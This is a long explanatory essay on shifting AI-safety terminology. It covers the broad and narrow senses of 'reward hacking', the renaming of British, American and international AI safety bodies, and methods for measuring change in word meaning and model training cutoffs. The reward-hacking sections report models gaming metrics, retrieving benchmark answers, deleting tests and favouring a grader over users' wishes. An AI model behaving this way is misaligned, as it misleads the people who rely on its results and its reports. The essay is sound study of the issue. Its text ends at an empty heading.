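In one of the eight settings, a model works in customer service for a software company and is supposed to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. If the model leaves out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count the difference as gaming. In another setting, a model reaches its sales quota by recording an invalid sale. Nobody was training the models on these ratings or quotas, which are just numbers that a model could make look good.

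Rogero's survey goes further by using "reward hack" for any "unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behavior". One of his examples is software from a 2018 study that was trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The software had partly learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. It learned from labelled examples, so there was no reward, and it only classified images. Used this way, the term covers almost any case in which a proxy is a poor guide to what people want.

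Most of the survey is about coding agents, and Rogero gathers his figures from other organisations:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a set of tasks called MirrorCode.
- Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had another model check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. It judged that 63% of the *successful* solutions had retrieved a known answer rather than working one out.
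- METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

These figures and o3's 0.7% come from different tasks, and METR counted attempts while Cursor counted successes, so the gap doesn't show that reward hacking has become a hundred times more common. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models reward hack more often. Two of the studies he cites found that they generally do, with exceptions for one company's models, and a third found the opposite.

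In 2016, reward hacking meant something that worked, but the newer usage also covers agents that don't get a high score. On one coding task, METR saw o3 repeatedly try to read answers that nobody had provided. METR still called this reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but admitted that it wasn't clear whether looking for answers that don't exist is really cheating. Rogero likewise includes sixteen failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover a benchmark's answers.

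### Can an agent hack a reward it never receives?

In April 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in *steve2152's Shortform*, his page of short notes, that he was confused about why everyone was calling o3's lying and cheating "reward hacking". He defined the term as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that the reward's designer did not want, and he thought it did not apply here. The examples people were sharing came from ordinary use, where there is no such reward.

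He worried about what had caused the cheating. OpenAI might have accidentally rewarded o3 for cheating during training. But he could also imagine that cheating had been impossible in training, and that the training had still made o3 so ruthless about achieving its objective that it cheated later when it had the chance. The result would be just as bad, but it wouldn't be reward hacking, because o3 would never have earned a reward by cheating.

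Another commenter pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a habit of writing code that handled only the specific cases in a test, which Anthropic had attributed to "reward hacking" during training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the idea that reward hacking in training might *explain* o3's cheating. He still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 had "reward-hacked" by editing their tests.

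Kei replied that the wider use was already common, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had used "reward hacking" for behaviour in evaluations. Kei also thought it was useful to have a word that covered the behaviour whether or not it happened in training. An outside evaluator like METR usually can't see which rewards a company used, so under Byrnes's definition it could watch a model rewrite the program that scores it and still not know whether to call that reward hacking.

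*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, from March 2026, makes the most detailed case for separate terms. It distinguishes "misspecified-reward exploitation", where training reinforces behaviour the developers did not want, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. A chatbot that learns to flatter because a reward model favoured flattery has exploited a misspecified reward without cheating on any task. Conversely, researchers have produced models that cheat on tests even though the training rewards were accurate, and others have produced such models by training them on documents *about* reward hacking.

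The cause of the cheating affects how developers can fix it. If a faulty reward taught a model to cheat, they can repair the reward. If the model cheats because training made it too persistent, they may have to make it more likely to report failure. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for faulty rewards in training and calling other cheating "task gaming". One commenter mentioned that some people just say "cheating".

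I think separate terms are better for discussing why a model misbehaves, and the main argument for the wider term is convenience. METR's footnote shows that a careful writer can use the wider term without hiding anything. But few readers check footnotes, and the word "reward" encourages them to assume a cause that nobody has demonstrated.

The alternative terms have problems too. "Cheating" suggests that the model knew better, which makes little sense for software that classifies scans. "Specification gaming" fits poorly with a case Byrnes invented, in which a customer writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and o3 deletes the tests. If the specification is what the customer wrote, o3 has disobeyed it rather than gamed it. Rauno Arike, who had proposed keeping "specification gaming" for objectives set by either a reward or a prompt, agreed that some cases like this were just failures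 to follow instructions.

The distinction would also matter less if a model aimed at reward for its own sake, because it would treat getting reward as a task and might cheat at it. According to the March 2026 post, there was no known example of such a model. In July, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that when they gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what its grader would approve, it favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Rogero's summary describes the preference as strong. This narrows the gap between the two senses, although following a grader is not quite the same as wanting reward.

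### Has the older sense disappeared?

The older sense of "reward hacking" is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. In one of its examples, a drone that earns reward for providing coverage hovers near users while its battery runs dangerously low. In another, a language model learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality, so the older sense applies to language models as well as to robots and games. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds its proofs on Laidlaw's formal definition.

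People writing about coding agents, however, now routinely use the term in its wider sense. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that "reward-hack / cheat" on very difficult tasks, as if the two words were interchangeable. In 2025, METR already called the wider use common.

The meaning of "reward hacking" has therefore broadened. The older sense is probably now the less common one in discussions of language-model agents, but this is much less likely to be true in reinforcement learning research. Nobody in these debates counted how often each sense appears, so it is unknown which is more common overall. Someone who asks what reward hacking is, without mentioning training or coding agents, could reasonably mean either.

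## How did "AI safety" come to be called "AI security"?

In 2024, Britain and the United States each had an AI Safety Institute, and both belonged to an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. All three had new names by the end of 2025, but only the British institute replaced "safety" with "security". The American institute's new name used "standards and innovation", and the network's used "measurement, evaluation and science".

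Cybersecurity specialists already used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. The British government mostly meant protecting people from attackers who use AI, so the renaming added a second meaning to the phrase.

### What the two phrases meant before 2025

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. By the time Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the term also covered deliberate misuse and loss of control. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) lists the institute's original concerns as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI, and, to a lesser extent, societal risks such as misinformation and bias.

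"AI security" was mainly a cybersecurity term. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had more than 50 experts rehearse their response to an AI security incident. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise dealt with incidents that threaten "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the AI system" or of systems and information connected to it. For example, an attacker might steal private data from a model, tamper with its behaviour or knock it offline.

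This sense is still in use. In January 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, listed its cybersecurity work on AI, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, controls for securing AI systems, and a contest to detect models sabotaged with harmful training examples.

Suppose a thief tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing customers' details. This is an AI security problem in the older sense, because someone has attacked an AI system. If the thief instead asks an ordinary chatbot to write convincing emails to those customers, nobody has attacked an AI system, but the British government would still count this as an AI security risk because AI is helping someone commit fraud.

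### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said the name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

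According to the announcement, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that other parts of his department were dealing with those matters. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. He added that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute".

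Ministers also maintained that very little was changing. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence he promised a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle's written statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) presented the new name as a correction that better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

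### Did the institute's work change?

Critics doubted that "always" was accurate. Meyer pointed out that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, had asked it to look at societal issues, including AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces biases when transport or emergency services use it. The institute had also invited applications for research grants on such topics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, told Meyer that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

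Kyle's statement is technically true on this point, because he claimed only that the work "doesn't centre on" bias. But the critics were right that the institute had narrowed its remit, because it had given bias some attention and then announced that it would not focus on it.

Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". This was a reasonable reading of the press release, whose examples all involved people misusing AI, but Kyle soon contradicted it in his letter. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore these risks, and told Parliament that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

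The institute's later publications support Kyle here. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has a chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts, which covers political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. So the institute dropped less than Meyer feared. It dropped bias, but "societal risks" is a much larger category, and the institute continued some of that work under its new name.

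Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a different criticism. She noted that the AI Security Institute would now work with the defence ministry's science organisation, at a time when AI companies were offering their models for military use. She warned that "under the banner of security" the government might test these models superficially and approve them before they were ready. She argued that the models have security weaknesses of their own and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf was relying on the older sense of "AI security", which she thought a government could neglect while pursuing the newer one.

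She was concerned about how thorough and independent the tests would be, and wanted them insulated from partnerships with industry. Whether she was right cannot be judged from a list of publications. The press release that announced the new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic, but that agreement was with another government unit and covered the use of AI in public services and research.

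### The American institute

A few months later, on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason was almost the opposite of Kyle's, who had presented security as the reason for a new name. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

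Yet several of the tasks that the US Department of Commerce gave the center concern security. CAISI was to help improve "the security of AI systems", which is the older sense of the word. It was also to test for capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which is close to the British sense. Its task of looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems involves both senses, because a backdoor is a weakness in the system and a threat to the country that uses it.

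Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models and deal with industry. Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. Both could be right, since an agency can run the same tests while its minister wants something different from the results.

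The AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advised on standards, kept the old name for almost another year. It became the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. One of its six task groups deals with "bias effects", so the Americans dropped the word "safety" but kept at least one subject that the British institute had excluded.

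### The network and the summits

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the network hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Just over a year later, members meeting in San Diego confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, the UK government attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group.

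The new name describes what the members do rather than what they hope to prevent. This may have made it easier to agree on, since the two most prominent members had by then each dropped "safety" but chosen different replacements. The official explanation does not mention this. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* treated the change as part of a pattern.

| Old name | New name | Date of change |
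|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announced 3 June 2025 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Early December 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | 29 May 2026 |
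| CAISI (US) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Between 29 September and 12 October 2026 |

The international AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their names earlier. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host named its own event, so "the AI Safety Summit" is still the correct name for the first one.

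Meyer reported that the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that he would talk about "AI opportunity". Britain renamed its institute a few days later, which Meyer thought was part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. The timing fits, and both countries had just refused to sign the summit's declaration, but this evidence is circumstantial. Britain also can't have been copying the American institute's name, which was still the AI Safety Institute.

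Summit titles also began to change before Trump returned to office. The 2024 Seoul meeting left "safety" out of its title, but the governments there still used the word in a statement of intent they signed on cooperation in "AI Safety Science".

### From "AI" to "SI"

The American center soon had to change its name again, this time because of the word "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that Trump had signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They do not have to change historical documents.

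The center was using its new name by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* called it CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in 2025, almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI". The page still has a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model from earlier in the year, when CAISI was the center's name.

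For now, this order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already means by "artificial intelligence", so only the name has changed. But researchers were already using "superintelligence" for systems much more capable than people. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, wrote in 2014 about aligning superintelligent machines that did not exist. In an American government document from October 2026, "SI" presumably includes existing software as simple as a spam filter. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, so the official meaning may change again.

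### Accidents as security incidents

"AI security" now includes some of what people used to call AI safety. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices deal with AI agents that act without instruction and undermine the rules or safeguards their operators set.

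Such an agent can behave this way without an outsider attacking it or a criminal using it. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called its behaviour an accident. However, the agencies based their advice on established procedures for handling cyber-attacks. They advised companies to watch for unexpected activity, shut the agent down, confirm that it is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government. The NSA contributed through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

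Borrowing these procedures makes practical sense because a company that finds something moving through its computers without permission has to contain it, whether it turns out to be a hacker or the company's own agent. Kyle had similarly included risks from the models themselves in the remit of a "security" institute.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). He argued that this overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In Britain, Birtwistle had similarly complained that the security framing left out bias.

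The new term also fits ordinary mistakes poorly. A medical chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose is unsafe, but few people would call the error a security risk unless someone had tampered with the chatbot. So "AI security" can't always replace "AI safety", even if it now covers weapons, crime and agents that escape control.

### Where "safety" is still the usual word

"AI safety" remains common outside the names of government bodies. The International AI Safety Report kept its title for its second edition, in February 2026. Kyle had cited the first edition by name in the letter explaining why his institute was dropping "safety" from its title. AI developers also still write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Fields such as nuclear power used this term long before AI companies did, so a change of wording in AI policy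 gives little reason to drop it.

Journalists use both "safety" and "security", sometimes for the same organisation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June on a bill to establish CAISI in law. In November, an Associated Press headline called the same body the "U.S. Center for AI Safety", 17 months after "safety" was dropped from its official name. The article gave the current name. The headline described what the center does, much as a newspaper might call the Federal Reserve "the US central bank".

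"Security" had meanwhile become a standard word in American policy. Trump's June order on AI was titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). But in September he asked AI companies for "self-policing" under what the Associated Press described as a voluntary safety pact. So both words are in current use, though only counts over many texts could show which is more common.

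"AI safety" is still a current term for the field in late 2026, because no government has renamed the field, and none could. Use of "AI security" is harder to judge, because defining it as protecting models from hackers is correct but leaves out most of what the British institute does.

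## How can a shift in usage be measured in text?

Finding out whether people who write "reward hacking" now mostly mean the behaviour of coding agents requires counting uses in dated texts. The weakest method is to count how often a term appears each year. A stronger method is to compare the words that surround it in different periods. The strongest is to read a sample of dated uses and label each one with its sense.

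### Counting words

Researchers usually report relative frequency, such as occurrences per million words, because a raw count goes up whenever there is more text. They can also compare the change with that of similar words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) examines words that chatbots overuse. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while matched baseline words became 4.5% less common. The change was statistically significant in all 34 languages, but the words became rarer in eight of them, so statistical significance alone does not show that a trend has the same direction in every language.

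A frequency count includes every occurrence of a word, whatever the writer meant by it. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with its research publications. They counted the occurrences of 75 groups of related words in each year. The table gives some of their counts for the website.

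| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |

In 2017, OpenAI mostly used "policy" in its reinforcement learning sense, in phrases such as "policy gradient". By 2023 and 2024, it was increasingly writing about governance, with phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". Counting the word alone would miss this shift, because "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024. Both senses are older than OpenAI, so this is a change in how common each sense is in one company's writing.

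Frequency can also rise without any change in meaning. The raw count of "safe" and "safety" on OpenAI's website rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, but OpenAI may simply have published more. Comparing words within the same year avoids this problem. "Safe" and "safety" together were about as common as "alignment" in 2022 and 17 times as common in 2024. This is good evidence that "alignment" became less common relative to "safety" on the site, but not that either word changed its meaning. Names also affect the counts. In 2019, for example, OpenAI was writing about Safety Gym, its set of test environments.

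A change in a word's frequency can still be a useful early sign of a change in meaning. *Measuring the Semantic Structure and Evolution of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) cites a 2015 finding that a word's frequency or grammatical role often shifts before its meaning does.

### Comparing a word's neighbours

Wilfley and colleagues noticed the change in "policy" by looking at the phrases around it. Researchers can automate this comparison with word vectors. A word's vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it. "Boat" and "ship" get similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences. If a word's vectors for two periods are far apart, people probably used it in different contexts in those periods. Researchers usually measure the gap with cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction.

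Researchers can't directly compare word vectors from two separate training runs, because each run orients its vectors arbitrarily. They therefore rotate one set to fit the other. If matrices A and B hold the vectors for the two periods, the best rotation W minimises ‖BW − A‖², the sum of the squared distances between each word's two positions. The fit is never perfect, and the leftover error can look like a change in meaning.

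Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, tested temporal referencing, which avoids the rotation. They pooled the texts from all periods and added a date to each occurrence of the words they were studying, so "computer" became "computer₁₉₂₀" or "computer₁₉₇₀", but left the surrounding words undated. A single training run then placed all the dated versions on one map.

To compare the methods, the researchers gave 356 words an artificial new sense by adding sentences that had originally contained a different word. As controls, they made another 356 words more frequent to the same degree without giving them a new sense. With aligned vectors, a simple test correctly classified only 37% of the control words as stable, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Temporal referencing raised this to 57%, but still reported a change in meaning for the other 43%.

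Temporal referencing also detected new senses more often when they were unrelated to the old ones (91%) than when they were related (78%). The two senses of "reward hacking" are closely related, so the shift between them is probably hard to detect. The method also assumes that the surrounding words keep their meanings. "Policy" often appears near "reward hacking", and OpenAI's use of "policy" shows that this assumption can fail.

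*DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) used aligned vectors to trace the word "AI" in web pages. Its closest neighbours in pages from 2011–2015 related to video game characters. In 2020–2021 they included chatbots, robots and unmanned vehicles, and in 2024 they included ChatGPT and "generative AI". But "AI" presumably stood for "artificial intelligence" throughout. The technology people were discussing had changed, and vectors cannot distinguish this from a change in the word's meaning.

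A single vector for each period also blends all of a word's senses, so researchers cannot use it to measure what share of uses has each sense. They can instead compute a vector for every occurrence and cluster the vectors, but someone still has to check whether the clusters match real senses.

### Labelling uses by sense

In *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) ran a competition for programs that detect changes in meaning. To get reliable answers to score the programs against, they drew up to 100 uses of each English, German and Swedish word from an early period and 100 from a later one. They mixed the uses together and asked people to rate pairs from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings). A program then grouped the uses into senses, mostly keeping pairs rated 3 or 4 together and separating pairs rated 1 or 2.

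The word "cell" illustrates the result. In the early sample, 12 uses mean a chamber, 18 are biological and none refer to a phone. In the later sample, the figures are 4, 11 and 18. The competition's first question was whether each word had gained or lost a sense, as "cell" did when people began to use it for phones. The second was how much the mix of senses had changed, which also takes account of the decline of the "chamber" sense. A prevalence change affects only the second.

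Schlechtweg and colleagues also paired each changed word with a stable one whose frequency had changed similarly, so a program could not do well just by detecting changes in frequency. Aligned vectors performed better on this task than the experiments in *Time-Out* might suggest. Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues used them in *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) and came first on the question of whether a word had gained or lost senses. Researchers still test new methods on this data, as in *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026).

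The same approach would work for "reward hacking". In an invented example, readers label 100 uses from an early period and find that 90 concern policies in training and 10 concern agents at run time. In 100 later uses, the split is 35 and 65.

| Sense | Early share | Later share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in training | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Agents at run time | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.375 |

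The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two such splits are by comparing each of them with their average:

- Early period: 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.625) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.375) ≈ 0.283
- Later period: 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0.625) + 0.65 × log₂(0.65/0.375) ≈ 0.223
- Divergence: (0.283 + 0.223) / 2 ≈ 0.25 bits

The divergence is 0 if the two splits are identical and 1 if the periods have no senses in common. If you draw one of the 200 uses at random, you need one bit of information to be certain which period it came from. Learning its sense gives you about a quarter of a bit on average.

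The invented shift of 0.25 would be large compared with those of the competition's English words. The competition's scores appear to be square roots of this measure, because the published counts for the Swedish word "ledning" give its published score of 0.34 when the square root is taken. On that scale, the invented shift scores about 0.50. The 37 English words averaged 0.24, even though their two periods, 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, were a century apart.

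It would still be a prevalence change, because both senses occur in both periods. The divergence also does not depend on how common the term is. If people used "reward hacking" 1,000 times in the early period and 10,000 times in the later one, the training sense would have grown from 900 uses to 3,500 while its share fell from 90% to 35%. If the split had stayed at 90% and 10%, the divergence would be 0 despite the tenfold rise in frequency.

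### Why is it hard to date a new sense?

A researcher can look for the first use of a new word like "doomscrolling" with a simple text search. When an existing term gains a new sense, the same search also returns the older uses, and someone has to read through them. A new sense is likely to be rare at first. If it makes up 2% of uses, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 13% of the time. Schlechtweg and colleagues set minimum numbers of uses to avoid mistaking random variation for a new sense, which is sensible but makes a sense appear to arrive later than it did.

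Another option is to compare recent texts with an old dictionary. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2025) counts a sense as novel if it occurs in the newer texts but not in a dictionary covering the older period. For a technical term like "reward hacking", a general dictionary may not have recorded even the older sense. The paper's models wrote definitions for uses that other people had already identified as novel, so they did not have to find the new senses. Even so, definitions were wrong, too broad or too narrow in 12 of 32 sampled Russian cases for the model that did best on this measure.

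The dates of the texts can be uncertain too. The *DHPLT* collection dates web pages by when a program downloaded them, so a page from its 2024 set may contain text from 2001. Authors also revise their pages, as Yudkowsky did with his Arbital page on alignment.

Many of these methods were built for changes over decades or centuries, but the wider use of "reward hacking" became common in less than ten years. *UoB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) describes an attempt to detect faster changes, particularly in slang, using Twitter posts.

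### When the sources change instead of the word

The invented figures for "reward hacking" could also arise if nobody changed how they used the term. Suppose reinforcement learning papers always use the training sense and blog posts about coding agents always use the run-time sense. A sample of 90 papers and 10 posts, followed by a sample of 35 papers and 65 posts, would give the same table and the same 0.25 bits.

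If blog posts now make up a larger share of all writing about reward hacking, the measured shift is a real change in prevalence, even though no individual writer has changed how they use the term. If the researcher just found recent posts easier to collect, the shift is an artefact. Counting papers and posts separately would show that neither group had changed its usage.

Research communities can be quite separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations took place within either AI safety or AI ethics. They also think the two communities disagree about what "alignment" means. A collection with a larger share of one community's papers in later years could therefore make the word's meaning seem to shift.

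Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, show how much the choice of conferences can affect the results. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. In 2025, 6.0% of the papers were about ethics, but only 4.2% were when three small conferences specialising in ethics and society were excluded. Dropping those three from the data partway through the period would make ethics research appear to decline.

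### What do the studies of AI safety research count?

Silva and Oduro found that AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. They classified papers with language models because keywords are ambiguous. "Alignment", for instance, can also mean matching up two images. Roytburg and Miller measured this problem by testing their keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. They therefore had a language model check the papers that matched, which reduced the collection from 11,831 to 6,442.

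The language models also made mistakes. When Silva and Oduro ran a second model on samples of their papers, one of the researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases.

Both studies count papers about a subject rather than uses of a term. Silva and Oduro applied one definition of AI safety to all six years. It covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, but excludes work on making narrower systems more robust. They acknowledge that older research agendas included such work under safety. A 2020 paper about making an image classifier robust would not count, even if its authors called it safety research. The rise from 0.5% to 6.4% is good evidence that the subject they defined has grown, but it may overstate growth in everything researchers have called AI safety.

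A broader search gives a very different picture of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found largely by searching for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Noise and outliers in data were the most common of the eight types of risk it identified, and undesirable behaviour was the least common. Searching for "robust" made this result more likely. The review left out the debates on forums such as LessWrong.

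These studies provide little evidence about whether "AI security" is replacing "AI safety", because none of them compares how often people use the two phrases. Roytburg and Miller told their model to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats, so their collection would be a poor source for the older sense of "AI security".

Wilfley and colleagues provide yearly counts of "alignment" on one company's website, but they did not sort the uses by sense. Silva and Oduro found 398 papers on alignment training and only 37 on agent foundations and alignment theory, the kind of work MIRI proposed in 2014. This suggests that conference papers are much more often about training models than about such theory, but it does not show what "alignment" means in those papers.

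There is even less evidence for "reward hacking". It is one of Roytburg and Miller's 114 safety keywords, but they do not report separate results for it. None of these studies sorts dated uses of the term by whether they refer to training or run time. One hundred labelled uses from each period would be enough to detect a shift as large as the one in the invented example, provided they came from the same mix of venues.

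## How do models trained at different times use these terms?

No published study appears to have compared how models with different training cutoffs define "alignment", "reward hacking" or "AI safety". Researchers have measured how far models' knowledge lags behind their stated cutoffs and how well models define other new words. These results are indirect evidence of how models might use the three terms, which would still need to be tested directly.

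### Why does usage lag behind the cutoff?

A developer trains a model on years of text, so a term's newer sense has to compete with all the older uses. Suppose that a model's training text ends in December 2025 and contains these invented numbers of uses of a term:

| Year | Uses of the term | Share in the newer sense | Uses in the newer sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
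| 2025 | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |
| Total | 6,000 | 42% | 2,500 |

Most uses from 2025 have the newer sense, but most uses in the training text as a whole still have the older one. The sense a model uses depends on the surrounding words as well as on how common each sense is in that text, but a bare question such as "What is reward hacking?" provides little context.

Training data also contains little text about the last few months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. Britain's AI Safety Institute had that name for 15 months before ministers changed it in February 2025. A model whose training data ended in March 2025 could have learned the new name from little besides the announcement and the first reactions to it.

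Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" to describe how up to date a model really is. They defined it for a particular source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. To find that version, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of 1/2. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

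Cheng and colleagues collected a version of each of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point was often broad, so they advised treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

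Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had effective cutoffs around March 2020, when the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. The more recent RedPajama models fitted 2019 versions of Wikipedia best, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and its new editions contain much old material. Developers also try to remove duplicates, but their methods miss copies that differ slightly, such as two versions of one Wikipedia article. The developers of one model in the study excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

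Duplicate pages left in the training text make an old sense harder to replace. If the invented training text above contained three copies of every page from 2023 and two of every page from 2024, it would have 10,000 uses of the term, only 33% of them in the newer sense.

A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia doesn't show when its knowledge of "reward hacking" ends, because people discuss the term mostly in papers and on forums. Cheng and colleagues' method also requires a model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release.

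### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

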